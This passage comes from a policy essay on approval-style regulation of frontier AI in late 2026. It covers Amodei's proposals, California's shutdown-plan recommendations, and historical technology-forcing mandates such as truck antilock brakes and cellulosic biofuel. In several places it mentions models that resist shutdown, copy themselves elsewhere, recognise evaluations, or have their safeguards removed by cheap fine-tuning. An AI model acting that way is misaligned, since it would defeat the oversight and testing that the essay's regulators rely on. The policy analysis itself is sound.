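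This version would put only part of the burden of proof on the developer. If the tests were properly done but inconclusive, the agency would have no grounds to stop the model. The 1938 drug law was similar in that a product went on sale unless an official found a reason to object. The limits on the agency would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, which are a real concern. But they would also leave the public exposed whenever evaluators could not tell whether a model was dangerous, which may be most of the time with frontier AI.

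Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 are stronger. He wants a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, not only when it releases one. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block training and internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He would also require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do in September.

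His fifth principle links safety standards to capability. According to Mynavi News (2026), once a model reached a certain level of capability, an agency could block its training or use unless it met that level's safety and security standards. The agency would not have to show that the model was about to cause harm. This part of his plan is closest to "no release until safety is shown", because a company would have to improve its safeguards before moving to the next level.

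The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human involvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing this wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

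The wait would give researchers time to study a model, but it would end on schedule whatever they found, unless the agency extended it. If training took no time, a company could still go through as many as four to six generations a year. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the periods were too short and that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically. A rule that ended the wait only when the researchers had answered specified questions would fit the rest of Amodei's plan better.

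Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes much of the plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. According to Common Dreams, he said the only bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger, a limit that Amodei's fifth principle would remove. Anthropic can answer this criticism by publicly supporting a bill that lets the government block models without that limit.

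### California's version

California's Government Operations Agency prepared the state's recommendations with its emergency services office and four outside experts. Wiblin, who supports the plan, calls it much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose.

Every major AI company would need a tested plan for shutting down its models, and an independent evaluator would check the plan. The company would have to look for ways the shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting it or copying itself elsewhere, or outsiders getting hold of the controls. Developers cannot yet guarantee a shutdown that would work in all of these cases. If danger were imminent and the company had not acted, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

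The recommendations place the burden of proof on the company more clearly than Anthropic's framework does. The company would have to prove to state-licensed evaluators, who would have full access to people and information, that it met the minimum standards. If it couldn't, a court could forbid it to develop further models until it did. Companies would also have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and the deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two.

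California would also regulate recursive self-improvement differently from Amodei. Companies would report every quarter the share of their computing power used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. A cap is harder to wait out than a 90-day delay, but the law would need to define AI research so that companies could not avoid the cap by relabelling their work.

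### Would foreign rivals overtake?

President Trump has argued that strict rules would let China catch up, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative website, says that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American labs and that no Chinese company would let Western auditors in.

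Approval rules don't always favour foreign companies. A German company needs the FDA's permission to sell a drug in America just as an American one does, and a rule on the sale of AI services could work the same way, though it would be harder to enforce against models that anyone can download. But an American rule on training cannot reach a laboratory in Beijing at all, so the objection that approval rules favour foreigners matters more the more regulators worry about what happens before release.

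Amodei's reply is to slow China down too. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing American models, so some of these measures would be useful whatever happens to the rest of Amodei's plan.

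Whether it would buy enough time depends on how long proving safety will take. Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

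Lifland is right that a short lead does not allow a long wait. The question about China needs separate answers for a 90-day delay and for a requirement that might take 10 years to meet. The delay may be feasible with better export controls, but the requirement almost certainly needs China's agreement. China's response so far is not encouraging. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Hot Air.

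### Would approval protect the largest companies?

A company that has already passed an expensive test benefits if smaller competitors can't afford it. This happened to some extent with drugs. In a 1990 study, Thomas found that FDA regulation greatly reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies, while the largest ones gained enough from weaker competition to make up for their own losses.

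Hot Air makes this case against Anthropic. It says draft legislation that the company circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^25 calculations to train, while today's frontier models take about 100 times as many. The published framework also uses 10^25, but it covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That second condition would exempt nearly all start-ups, so the objection is much stronger against a bill without it.

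Hot Air also claims that the available evaluators come from a movement closely tied to Anthropic. The article supports this mostly with insinuation, though qualified outside evaluators are scarce. Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. It also suggests that a government agency rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign the top-rated ones. Random assignment is a good idea because evaluators should not depend on developers for work, just as steamboat inspectors should not have depended on owners for pay. This only works if there are enough evaluators to choose from.

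Approval can also help large companies by giving them a certificate they have not really earned. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies could go on as before "with a stamp of approval". thezvi says that Anthropic has written one safety document to comply with California law and another that describes what it actually intends to do, and fears that a less careful company could easily game a risk report.

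This is a better objection than the one about start-ups, which lawmakers could meet by exempting small companies. Rewording the law would not give evaluators the test they lack. If the authority must decide anyway, it will be under pressure to accept whatever evidence the companies have.

### When a standard becomes a ban

The authority's alternative is to refuse everything. Karnofsky thought mature ways of measuring AI risk could take decades to develop, so a law that demanded them would amount to a ban until they existed. Supporters of the restrictive view accept this. If nobody can show that a product won't cause a catastrophe, they see no injustice in keeping it off the market.

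*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes requiring proof of safety even earlier. CFG argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because someone could steal the model or it could learn to recognise the test. Users can also change a model after it has passed. In one study, researchers removed a model's safeguards with extra training that could cost less than $200. CFG therefore wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to develop, and to require safety guarantees before development begins.

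But much of the evidence about a system comes from building it. Drug companies can learn something from animals before they treat a person, as AI developers can from smaller models. But if larger models behave in new ways, as CFG itself warns, evidence from smaller ones can never guarantee that they are safe. In practice, this kind of rule would ban the most capable systems, and it would be more honest to debate it as a ban.

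Opponents also dispute the danger that would justify such a ban. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it without drastic measures. If so, restrictions meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do more harm than good. The paper instead proposes reducing uncertainty and making society better able to withstand accidents. The hacks of 2026 show that companies can temporarily lose control of today's agents, which makes it harder to assume that people will stay in control, but they don't show that superintelligence is close.

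A simple calculation shows why the two sides disagree so strongly. Suppose a year's delay would cost the world $1 trillion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. No experiment can currently establish how large the risk is. People who think it is below 1 percent will always reject the delay, while those who put it at 20 percent may accept several years.

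Drug law has a partial solution. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on early, indirect evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, and require the company to confirm the benefit later. An AI regulator could similarly allow limited use under supervision while evidence accumulates. This would suit a model whose likely failures are small and visible, but it would not help much with one that might behave well until it could do something irreversible.

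The authority also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because nobody can prove the risk is zero. Aircraft regulators use a figure of one in a billion flight hours. Anthropic's framework refers to a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" without giving a number. Under the same law, an official who took this to mean one chance in ten would approve nearly everything, while one who took it to mean one in a million might approve nothing.

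### The politics in December 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the federal proposals. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on voluntary promises, and Amodei's principles outline a law that nobody has yet written in full. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas.

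Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes usually needed to pass the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expected the administration to veto anything Congress passed.

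Narrower measures are more likely to win support. Wiblin expects wide support for export controls and for rules that protect model weights from theft, and sees signs of similar support for incident reports, whistleblower protection and off switches. None of these would stop a company from releasing a model that it could not show to be safe.

California may act sooner. Its legislature returns on 7 December, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house. Gavin Newsom, the outgoing governor, supports the recommendations. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, but he did not mention the cap on AI research when he welcomed the report. Companies could challenge a law in court, arguing, for example, that California was regulating conduct outside its borders or that the shutdown power denied them due process.

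A law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Wiblin thinks this could be too late, because he believes full recursive self-improvement might begin as early as summer 2027. Legislators could make the law effective immediately with a two-thirds vote, though he expects the need for extra votes would weaken it. The governor could instead call a special session, where a simple majority is enough, but the law would take effect only about three months after the session ended.

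## How firms respond to a standard: research, delay and free-riding

Supporters of technology-forcing safety laws expect a deadline to make companies pay for research, while critics expect companies to spend the money lobbying for more time. American carmakers did both in the 1970s. Which one a company favours depends largely on whether it expects the government to enforce the law.

### When does research pay?

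Suppose the law will require a safety feature by a certain deadline. A company can spend R on research into the feature, and the research succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, adding the feature to products costs a further C. A company without the feature at the deadline pays a penalty F if the government enforces the rule, which happens with probability q.

A company that does no research expects to pay qF. A company that does research pays R, and then pays C if it succeeds or risks the penalty if it fails. Its expected cost is R + pC + (1 − p)qF. Research is therefore the cheaper choice when

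q > R/(pF) + C/F

Suppose R is $100 million, C is $200 million and F is $2 billion. If the research has an even chance of success, it pays as long as the probability of enforcement is above 0.2. If the research has a one-in-ten chance, that threshold rises to 0.6. With a one-in-20 chance it is 1.1, which no probability can reach, so the company would rather pay the penalty than do the research even if it were certain of being caught. A penalty that works well for a nearly finished technology can therefore have no effect when the technology is very immature.

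A larger penalty would help in principle. Doubling F to $4 billion brings the last threshold down to 0.55. But companies may not believe that a very large penalty would be imposed. Carmakers had good reason to doubt that Congress would shut down their industry over the 1970 exhaust limits.

Lobbying is an alternative to research because it can lower q, the chance of enforcement. Suppose the company whose research has an even chance of success thinks enforcement is also an even chance. It expects to pay $1 billion if it does nothing and $700 million if it does the research. If $50 million of lobbying would cut the chance of enforcement to 0.2, the company could skip the research and expect to pay $450 million in total. A company that already has the technology would want enforcement, since it would hurt only its competitors.

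Companies also act on what they expect a future law to require. Taylor and colleagues found that both regulation and the anticipation of it stimulated invention in pollution controls for power stations.

### What rivals do

The example so far treats q as fixed, but a government can punish one company that misses a deadline much more easily than a whole industry. If one carmaker complies, its competitors can no longer say the task is impossible, and people can still buy cars. If nobody complies, enforcement may leave no cars to buy.

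Suppose two companies each have an even chance of success if they do research, and the government will enforce the rule with probability 0.9 if either complies but 0.1 if neither does. A company whose rival is doing research faces an average enforcement risk of 0.5, above the threshold of 0.2, so it should do research too. If the rival is doing nothing, the risk is 0.1 and research is a waste of money.

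Either situation can last, because neither company gains by changing course alone. But the companies are much better off when both do nothing, since each then expects to pay $200 million, compared with $700 million when both do research. This gives them a reason to hold back together, with or without an explicit agreement. The American government accused carmakers of doing this in its antitrust case over pollution controls, but the case was settled and the accusation was never proven.

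An outside supplier can upset the arrangement, because it pays no penalty and makes money only if the rule is enforced. Engelhard had good reason to show that catalysts would last on unleaded fuel. Lee and colleagues describe other chemical and electronics companies entering the emission-control business to sell catalysts, the ceramic blocks that hold them, and sensors. A mandate is more likely to succeed when companies like these could solve the problem than when only the regulated companies have the knowledge and equipment to try.

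*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) used game theory to study these incentives among carmakers and their regulator. A decade later, *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, by Gersbach and Glazer, analysed rules that work only if companies first make investments they cannot undo. A company may refuse to invest so that compliance stays expensive and the regulator has to abandon the rule. Economists call this a hold-up problem because one side gets a better deal by refusing to commit.

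Gersbach and Glazer show that a tax on emissions may not solve the problem, but that tradable permits can. Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, explains why with a model of many small companies. The regulator waits to see how many of them invest in cleaner equipment, then gives every company the same limit. If most have invested, the limit is strict, and the companies that held back regret it. If few have, the limit is lenient, and the companies that invested did so for nothing. As in the two-company example, everyone invests or nobody does. Companies may complain about unpredictable regulation when they are actually uncertain whether the others will invest.

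Tradable permits reverse the incentive not to invest. If few companies invest, permits become scarce and expensive, so a company that does invest can profit by selling the ones it no longer needs. Gersbach and Glazer find that the prospect of expensive permits can be enough to make every company invest, even if nobody ends up trading.

Joint inaction is less certain than these models may suggest. Karp's model has only one outcome, rather than two, if each company has slightly different private information about the market. The companies then invest as much as a well-meaning planner would want, given that permits cannot be traded. Each company in the model is also too small to influence the regulator alone. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so a tacit agreement to hold back is easier, but a single success is also harder to ignore.

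Tradable permits would be of little use for most of the disputed AI properties. Companies can trade tonnes of carbon dioxide because one tonne does about as much damage as another. A government could hardly sell the right to release an AI system that does not respond to its off switch. It would need another way to reward the first company to comply, such as exclusive access to government contracts until others catch up.

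### Two agencies and one industry

The car industry shows how the same companies responded to different regulators. Around 1970, the EPA demanded much cleaner exhaust from carmakers and NHTSA demanded airbags. Catalytic converters were on American cars by 1975, but airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 model year.

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute this difference to politics and to how the government carried out each mandate, rather than to the complexity or cost of the two technologies. According to Lee and colleagues, Gerard and Lave's earlier work stressed that the EPA needed Congress to grant long delays, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own rule. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from fighting the airbag rule.

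Lee and colleagues agree that the two cases are close to an ideal natural experiment, but object that Gerard and Lave treat technology as a "black box". Gerard and Lave assume that carmakers could have had both devices ready in time, since they had introduced airbags by 1973 and converters by 1975. Lee and colleagues reply that a device's first appearance is weak evidence of how hard it is to make it work well, especially when carmakers and suppliers have to develop it together. The airbag deaths of the 1990s suggest that the design still had serious problems 20 years after the first road tests.

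In terms of the example, Gerard and Lave explain the outcome by the chance of enforcement, q, and Lee and colleagues explain it by the chance of success, p. The exhaust rules give some support to Lee and colleagues. The same Congress set all three limits in the same law and assigned them to the same agency, but the hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the more difficult nitrogen oxide limit 18 years late. Gerard and Lave's explanation alone cannot account for that gap, though it helps explain why the airbag rule changed with almost every administration.

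The courts may also have mattered. In their history of NHTSA, Mashaw and Harfst argue that severe defeats in court helped push the agency away from writing rules. By the mid-1980s it had largely turned to recalling defective cars, which judges were more willing to support. Since the 1990s it has written rules again, but mostly to spread technology that already exists. A comparison of two agencies cannot separate the effect of the courts from the effects of the power to grant delays or the difficulty of the engineering.

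### Positive train control

Congress itself set the deadline for positive train control, and then had to extend it. The system tracks a train's position and speed by radio and applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. In September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. A month later, Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals.

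The basic technology existed. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had used a version on part of its Boston–Washington line since 2000, and freight railroads were running trials. But one railroad's locomotives often run on another's tracks, so dozens of companies needed equipment that worked together. They also had to find radio frequencies, map tens of thousands of miles of track and write new software. In 2013 the federal communications regulator stopped the railroads from putting up antenna poles for about a year while it worked out how to review the effect on historic and tribal sites.

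By 2015 nearly every railroad was going to miss the deadline. Several said that from January they would stop carrying toxic chemicals or passengers on the affected lines rather than break the law. This would have interrupted commuter services and the supply of chlorine for drinking water. Two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018.

This weakens the idea that a deadline is credible when only Congress can change it. Congress has much the same reason as an agency to extend it when a whole industry is unready and the public depends on that industry. The railroads had spent billions of dollars on the system by then, so we can't conclude that they were holding back on purpose.

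The second deadline was better designed. Railroads had to submit new schedules and report their progress every year, and the government could fine them for missing their own milestones. A railroad could get up to two more years, but only if it had installed its equipment, secured its radio frequencies and met other conditions. One railroad's failure therefore no longer helped another. By the end of 2020, the system was running on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track that required it.

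The mandate got railroads to install the system, but the delay did harm. In December 2017 an Amtrak train took a 30-mile-per-hour curve in Washington State at about 80 and derailed, killing three people. The track did not yet have a working system, and federal investigators concluded that one would have prevented the crash.

It is less clear whether the mandate was worth the cost. In 2010 the railroad regulator estimated that it would cost about 20 times as much as the accidents it prevented. Federal investigators have counted about 150 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented, which killed around 300 people. That is about six deaths a year, so it will take many years to measure how many lives the system saves. The system does little to protect trespassers and people at level crossings, who account for most deaths on American railroads.

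### When one company relies on another

Railroads had to make their equipment work together, but each was responsible for its own trains. With AI, two companies often contribute to the safety of one product. For example, a smaller medical software company may adapt a large developer's general model to summarise doctors' notes for a hospital. A safety rule can apply to the developer, the company that adapts the model, or both.

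*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses this choice with a mathematical model in which the two companies are called the generalist and the specialist. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The generalist then builds an AI model with some level of safety, and the specialist can raise that level before selling the product. The two share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product.

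In a simple version with equal shares, suppose the generalist makes the model safe to level x and the specialist raises it to y. Their profits are

generalist: y/2 − x²

specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

The costs are squared because each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 3/16, or about 0.188.

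Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist alone, slightly below the 0.5 that the product already reaches. The specialist must now reach 0.49 whatever the generalist does, so the generalist can therefore spend nothing on safety. The specialist does all the safety work and makes a profit of only 0.005, which is still slightly better than leaving the market. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

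The drop can be larger. With these numbers, the generalist prefers to stop contributing once the specialist's requirement is above 0.375, so a requirement just over that level would cut safety by about a quarter. Below that level, the generalist would lose too much revenue by contributing nothing. If the requirement is at least 0.5 and the specialist meets it, the product cannot become less safe than it was.

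In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article on the model, Laufer compares this to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks, knowing that each restaurant has to inspect the food anyway.

The table compares five possible rules. The first and last rows match a worked example by Laufer and colleagues, and the other rows use the same formulas.

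| Rule | Generalist's contribution | Safety of the product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

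When strong requirements apply to both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. They could not reach this result with a promise alone. If the generalist voluntarily contributed 0.5, the specialist would do best by adding only 0.25. The generalist would then earn 0.125, less than it earns with no rule. It can predict this, so it never contributes that much. The law solves the problem by requiring the specialist to contribute its share. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

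A strict requirement on the specialist alone can produce an equally safe product in this example. But the specialist then only breaks even, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of the market. The main advantage of regulating both companies here is that both have a reason to stay in business.

These results do not depend on the particular numbers. In a fuller version of the model, where companies choose how much to spend on performance as well as safety, Laufer and colleagues prove that for all costs of this general form, some weak rule will backfire, provided both companies would spend something on both safety and performance without regulation. They also let the two companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue after hearing about the rule. In simulations of nearly 50,000 combinations of rules and shares, weak rules could still backfire under all three bargaining methods they tried.

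### What if buyers don't pay for safety?

Both of the paper's main findings depend heavily on the assumption that safer products earn more money. If buyers won't pay extra for safety, companies will generally spend nothing on it without a law, unless safety work also makes good performance cheaper to achieve. A weak rule cannot reduce safety when companies would have spent nothing on it anyway.

The benefit to companies can disappear too. If buyers in the simple example paid only a tenth as much for safety, the unregulated level would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The requirements that had raised both companies' profits would cost each company 0.25 and bring in 0.05, so both would leave the market. Real AI companies also earn money from performance, so they might keep selling, but the rule would reduce their profits and give them good reason to oppose it.

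The model therefore fits the accuracy of medical software much better than a safeguard against helping someone build a weapon. A hospital will pay for accuracy, and a developer might well leave more of the checking to the medical software company if the law made that company responsible. Few customers pay extra for an AI model that refuses dangerous requests. The enforcement example is a better guide for such safeguards, because companies mainly weigh the cost of compliance against the chance of a penalty.

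The model leaves out other important features of the AI industry. It assumes that the regulator can measure safety and always punishes violations. It mostly considers one generalist and one specialist, so it does not show whether competition would stop a developer from cutting corners. The specialist can only add safety, but in practice a company that adapts an AI model can weaken its safeguards, by accident or on purpose. Laufer says in his article that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

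Even so, the model is a useful warning about rules that cover only particular uses of AI. Wang, Selbst and colleagues favour regulating uses because general models are so hard to test. If such a rule requires little more than companies already do, it could encourage the developers of general models to do less. A technology-forcing rule avoids this danger at first, because it requires more than any company currently achieves. But a regulator that keeps relaxing the rule because the industry isn't ready may eventually end up with a weak one.

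## Four mandates that outran the technology

If a regulator refuses to relax a rule and the technology isn't ready by the deadline, companies may have to sell equipment that fails or pay for a product that nobody makes. American mandates on truck brakes, plant-based fuel, handguns and electric cars all required technology that engineers could not yet deliver, and each went wrong in a different way.

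### Truck brakes that failed on the road

A heavy truck needs much more road to stop than a car. If the driver brakes hard enough to lock the wheels, the trailer can swing round towards the cab, which truckers call jackknifing. In 1970 NHTSA proposed requiring trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 miles per hour within 217 feet, while staying inside a 12-foot lane and not locking any wheel for more than a moment.

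The proposal left the method to manufacturers, but most of them saw only one way to comply. They needed stronger brakes, particularly on the front axle, to stop the truck within the required distance, and an antilock device to keep those brakes from locking the wheels. The device was a small computer on each axle that sensed when a wheel was about to lock and briefly released the brake. The agency had reason to think manufacturers could comply, because some cars and aircraft already had antilock brakes and some trucks could easily stop within the required distance.

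The standard took effect for trailers in January 1975 and for trucks in March, about three years later than NHTSA had first proposed. By then the agency had also lengthened the permitted stopping distance. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on the standard, *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), gives the new distance as 258 feet, but the agency's later history gives 245.

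The serious problems began with mass production. General Motors told NHTSA that the stopping distances of similar trucks could differ by up to 20 percent because their brake parts varied. Every truck had to meet the limit, so manufacturers made the brakes even stronger to leave a margin. Radio signals also interfered with some of the antilock computers, and brakes failed without warning.

Trucking companies found that many of the antilock devices did not work. Consolidated Freightways checked some of its trailers and found that 65 percent had faulty antilock systems, and a second survey in March 1976 found 48 percent. General Motors found 59 percent out of order in its own check. These checks covered few vehicles, and much of the industry was fighting the rule, but sampling error or bias could hardly explain failure rates this high. Some drivers disconnected warning lights that flashed constantly,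 much as motorists had disabled the seat-belt interlock. Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses when they arrived.

Antilock added $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of a truck, and when it broke, the driver had unusually powerful front brakes and nothing to stop the wheels from locking. A truck that met the standard on a test track could therefore be more dangerous on the road than the older truck it replaced.

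NHTSA kept increasing the permitted stopping distance, which reached 293 feet in 1976, and suspended the rule for buses. But it collected little evidence of its own. It had tested only three of the new tractor-trailers in the summer of 1975, and by July 1976 it had not checked whether any trucks in use complied. Meanwhile, the American Trucking Associations and Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, had sued.

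The Ninth Circuit agreed with NHTSA that trucks needed better brakes, but ruled in April 1978 that the agency had put the standard into effect before it was practicable. The judges struck down the 60-mile-per-hour stopping distances, which removed the need for antilock devices. They said NHTSA could require antilock again once it had convincing evidence that the devices were reliable on trucks in use. Most of the standard survived, as Levin (1978) explained to a trailer manufacturer in *FMVSS Interpretation*. Companies that had already bought the equipment were left with it. According to a letter from NHTSA, one truck owner asked through his senator in 1979 whether the government would pay him back.

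### How antilock came back

After the ruling, American manufacturers stopped developing and producing antilock brakes for heavy vehicles. NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995) reports that one of them, A-C Sparkplug, had been making about 180,000 units a year and by 1984 was making about 500. Hardly any American truck owners would buy antilock brakes unless the law required them.

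Development continued in Europe. Bosch began selling a digital antilock system for cars in 1978, and European suppliers soon offered similar systems for trucks. By 1987 about 4.5 percent of trucks in Western Europe had antilock, though the law did not yet require it. NHTSA surveyed European and Australian fleets and then followed 200 American truck tractors with antilock through two years of ordinary service. Only 19 antilock components failed, or about one for every ten tractors. The 1970s surveys counted the devices that were broken at a single point in time, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the improvement was clearly large.

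Europe began requiring antilock brakes on new types of heavy truck in October 1991. Congress told American regulators to consider requiring them the same year, and in 1995 NHTSA issued a new rule. It covered truck tractors from March 1997, other air-braked trucks and trailers from March 1998, and trucks with hydraulic brakes from March 1999, and it required a light in the cab to warn the driver of a fault. The Federal Highway Administration's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Antilock Brake Systems* made trucking companies responsible for keeping the systems working.

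The second rule was less purely a performance standard. NHTSA required a system that measured wheel slip and adjusted the brakes in response, and added a single test on a slippery curve for truck tractors. The agency had considered relying on tests alone, but specifying the kind of device was more practical than testing on wet, dry and icy roads with different loads and speeds. Leaving the method open, as economists usually prefer, works less well when no affordable test can cover the conditions in which the product has to work.

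NHTSA eventually got short stopping distances too. Its 2009 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems*, requires about 99 percent of new heavy truck tractors to stop within 250 feet, close to what the agency had demanded in 1975.

The 1975 mandate probably deserves little credit for this. It created a large market for antilock in the United States, but the market collapsed with the rule, and Europeans did much of the later development. American engineers may have learned from the early failures, but those failures may also have made truck owners distrust antilock for years and delayed its return.

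### A fuel that nobody made

The truck industry had a device to install, but in 2007 Congress mandated the use of a fuel that nobody was producing on a commercial scale. Cellulosic biofuel is made from tough plant material, such as switchgrass or corn stalks, and produces lower greenhouse gas emissions than ordinary corn ethanol. Under the law, oil refiners and importers had to buy 100 million gallons of it for 2010, rising every year to 16 billion gallons in 2022.

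Congress knew this might not happen, so it told the EPA to forecast production before each year began and, if the forecast was below the required volume, to lower the requirement to match. The table shows what happened in the first four years.

| Year | Volume in the 2007 law (millions of gallons) | EPA's forecast | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 | 0 |
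| 2012 | 500 | 8.7 | about 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 6.0 | about 0.8 |

The law adjusts gallons for energy content and the first three forecasts do not, but the adjustment is tiny compared with the differences in the table.

The waiver cut the requirement by at least 95 percent every year, yet refiners still had to account for fuel that did not exist. They could do so by buying credits from the EPA, and for 2011 they owed about $6.8 million. That was very little money for the oil industry but an odd penalty, because no refiner could have avoided it by buying the fuel.

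The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group, challenged the EPA's 2012 forecast in court. The EPA had relied partly on what fuel producers said they would make, although they had predicted significant production for 2011 and delivered none. It had also chosen a higher figure than the government's energy statisticians had projected, and said that a low forecast might depress the market for the fuel.

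The D.C. Circuit's *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) rejected this approach. The judges accepted that the EPA could ask producers for estimates, as long as it treated them with caution. But Congress had asked for a prediction, so the agency had to aim for accuracy and could not favor a high number to encourage the industry. Later that year the EPA set the 2013 requirement at 6 million gallons, which again proved far too high. After two oil industry groups objected, the EPA agreed to reconsider the requirement and cut it to about 810,000 gallons.

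The D.C. Circuit also explained why it did not regard the forecast as ordinary technology-forcing. With exhaust or diesel engines, the companies under pressure had the expertise to solve the problem. Here the government put pressure on refiners, while the fuel producers had the expertise and stood to profit. The court summed up the government's message to producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers."

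This distinction is useful but less sharp than the judges made it sound. Carmakers also depended on outside suppliers for catalysts, and refiners could invest in biofuel companies, as Shell and BP did. The bigger difference is that a catalyst supplier had a prototype that mainly needed the right fuel, while biofuel producers still had to show that they could run a full-sized plant.

The waiver also removed refiners' reason to fear a large penalty if the whole effort failed, because it shrank the requirement to match expected supply. The mandate became close to a promise that somebody would buy whatever producers managed to make. The credits limited the value of that promise, because a refiner would not pay much more for the fuel than the cost of gasoline plus a credit, which was 78 cents a gallon for 2012.

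Abengoa, DuPont and a joint venture called POET-DSM opened large plants in Kansas and Iowa in 2014 and 2015. They struggled with practical problems such as handling dirty bales of crop waste, and all three had stopped commercial production by 2020.

Official production nevertheless rose after 2014, when the EPA decided that gas from landfills and some other sources could count as cellulosic if vehicles used it as fuel. The technology was already familiar, and the gas soon supplied nearly all of the total. For 2022 the EPA required 630 million gallons, about 4 percent of what Congress had planned. The mandate helped spread the use of landfill gas, but it did not produce a large supply of the liquid fuel Congress wanted.

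### A gun that dealers were afraid to sell

New Jersey tried to avoid guessing when the technology would be ready. In 2002 it passed a law on personalized handguns, often called smart guns, which only an authorised person can fire, so a child who finds one or a thief who steals one cannot use it. The gun might recognise its owner's fingerprint or a radio tag in a ring or watch. No such gun was on sale at the time, so legislators set the law's deadline to run from the first sale.

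The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* required the state's attorney general to report every six months on whether smart guns were available. They would count as available once a manufacturer had delivered a single production model to a dealer in any American state. About three years after that, New Jersey dealers would have to stop selling almost all other new handguns. The law exempted antiques, guns for certain shooting competitions, and guns for the police and armed forces.

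On paper, this avoided the main fault of the biofuel law, since the requirement could not begin before the product existed. The attorney general also had to confirm that a smart gun was as reliable as ordinary handguns. The company that made the first acceptable model could expect to sell it in a state of more than eight million people where its competitors' ordinary guns were illegal.

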